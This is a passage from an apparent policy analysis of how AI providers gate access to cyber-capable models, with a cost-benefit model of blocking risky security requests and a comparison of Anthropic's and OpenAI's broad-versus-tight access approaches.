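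A vulnerability count also overstates the protection gained, because attackers would never have used most of the flaws and developers still have to fix them. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws has become easy, and the bottleneck is now verifying them and the steps that follow. If a software project already has more reports than it can handle, giving another thousand people a tool that finds flaws may do little for defence, while a tool that writes and tests good patches could do much more.

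### A cost-benefit estimate

The estimate below covers a million security sessions and compares blocking risky requests with allowing them. It starts without verified access.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of sessions | 0.01%, 0.5% or 5% | Assumption |
| Malicious sessions blocked | 90% | Assumption |
| Legitimate sessions blocked | 10% | Assumption |
| Loss per legitimate session blocked | $50 | Assumption |
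| World cost of cybercrime per year | $500 billion | Anthropic's rough figure |
| Part caused by attackers using hosted AI | 10% | Assumption |
| Malicious AI sessions per year | 2.5 million | Middle case of the bottom-up count, at an assumed 20 requests per session |
| Part of the harm due to AI uplift | 10% | Assumption |
| Part of the uplift regained elsewhere | 50% | Assumption |

Dividing 10% of $500 billion among 2.5 million malicious sessions gives $20,000 of harm per session. The uplift is a tenth of that, or $2,000, and attackers regain half of it elsewhere. Blocking a malicious session therefore prevents $1,000 of harm, a twentieth of the $20,000.

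The next table gives the net benefit of blocking for this value and two others.

| Harm prevented per malicious session blocked | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% | Blocking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (little uplift) | −$5.0 million | −$4.8 million | −$2.5 million | 10% |
| $1,000 (calculated above) | −$4.9 million | −$0.5 million | +$40 million | 0.55% |
| $100,000 (rare, very large losses) | +$4.0 million | +$445 million | +$4.5 billion | 0.006% |

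In the top row, blocking costs more than it saves even when one session in 20 is malicious. This row could describe requests for help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, such as an explanation of a well-known attack or a simple scanner. In the bottom row, blocking saves more than it costs even when only one session in 10,000 is malicious. The $100,000 could come from a 1-in-100,000 chance that a malicious session leads to an additional loss of $10 billion. OpenAI prepares for events on this scale, including an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system and an intrusion into international finance.

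The bottom row can't apply to all security requests. With 2.5 million malicious sessions a year, it would imply 25 losses of $10 billion each, which together equal half the estimated annual cost of all cybercrime. It may be reasonable for a narrow group of requests, such as exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

Defenders can also prevent large losses, which the $50 figure doesn't include. If one wrongly blocked session in 10,000 would have led to a fix that prevented a $1 million attack, the average loss per wrong block would triple to $150. In the middle row, blocking would then save more than it costs only above a base rate of about 1.6%, and at a base rate of 0.5% its net cost would rise from $0.5 million to about $10 million.

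Verified access improves the result at the same base rate. Suppose verified users account for 70% of the sessions that would otherwise be wrongly blocked and 2% of the malicious sessions. With the original $50, exempting verified users turns the middle row's $0.5 million loss at 0.5% into a $2.9 million gain, before counting the cost of the checks. The gain is this large because professional testers, who trigger the most blocks, also have the most reason to apply.

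### Broad access or tight control

OpenAI argues for broad access because it sees a limited "defender's window" in which organisations can fix their systems before attackers have equally capable AI. Small utilities and local governments have the least staff to do this, and a programme that starts with large technology companies reaches them last. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access and training, mainly for such organisations.

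The argument depends on how much defenders can fix within that time. Delaying broad access does harm if a town's water company could use it to patch its system within a month. But if the flaw is in equipment that the company can replace only once in ten years, broad access mostly helps attackers.

Anthropic's original case for tight control relied on this difference in speed. Restricting access gave the makers of widely used software an early start, so that one repair could protect millions of users before similar models became common. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* added that the company lacked safeguards strong enough for general release of Mythos's hacking abilities, and knew of no other developer that had them. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model leaked, an attacker could use such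 exploits against every machine whose owner hadn't yet installed the fixes.

The cases for broad access and for restriction are strongest for different activities. Finding and repairing flaws in one's own code has large benefits, so broad access to AI help with this seems justified even if a fairly high share of requests is malicious. Writing exploits for unpatched flaws in systems that millions of people use can cause very large losses, so tight control makes sense even if nearly everyone who asks is honest. Providers should review the controls regularly, because a restriction that prevents a lot of harm this year may prevent little once open-weight models have the same ability.

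Tight control also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is becoming a competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A testing firm that can't get into the higher tiers may lose customers to one that can, even if the excluded firm has better staff. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Rejected applicants can sometimes apply again, but an independent appeal would protect them better against mistakes.
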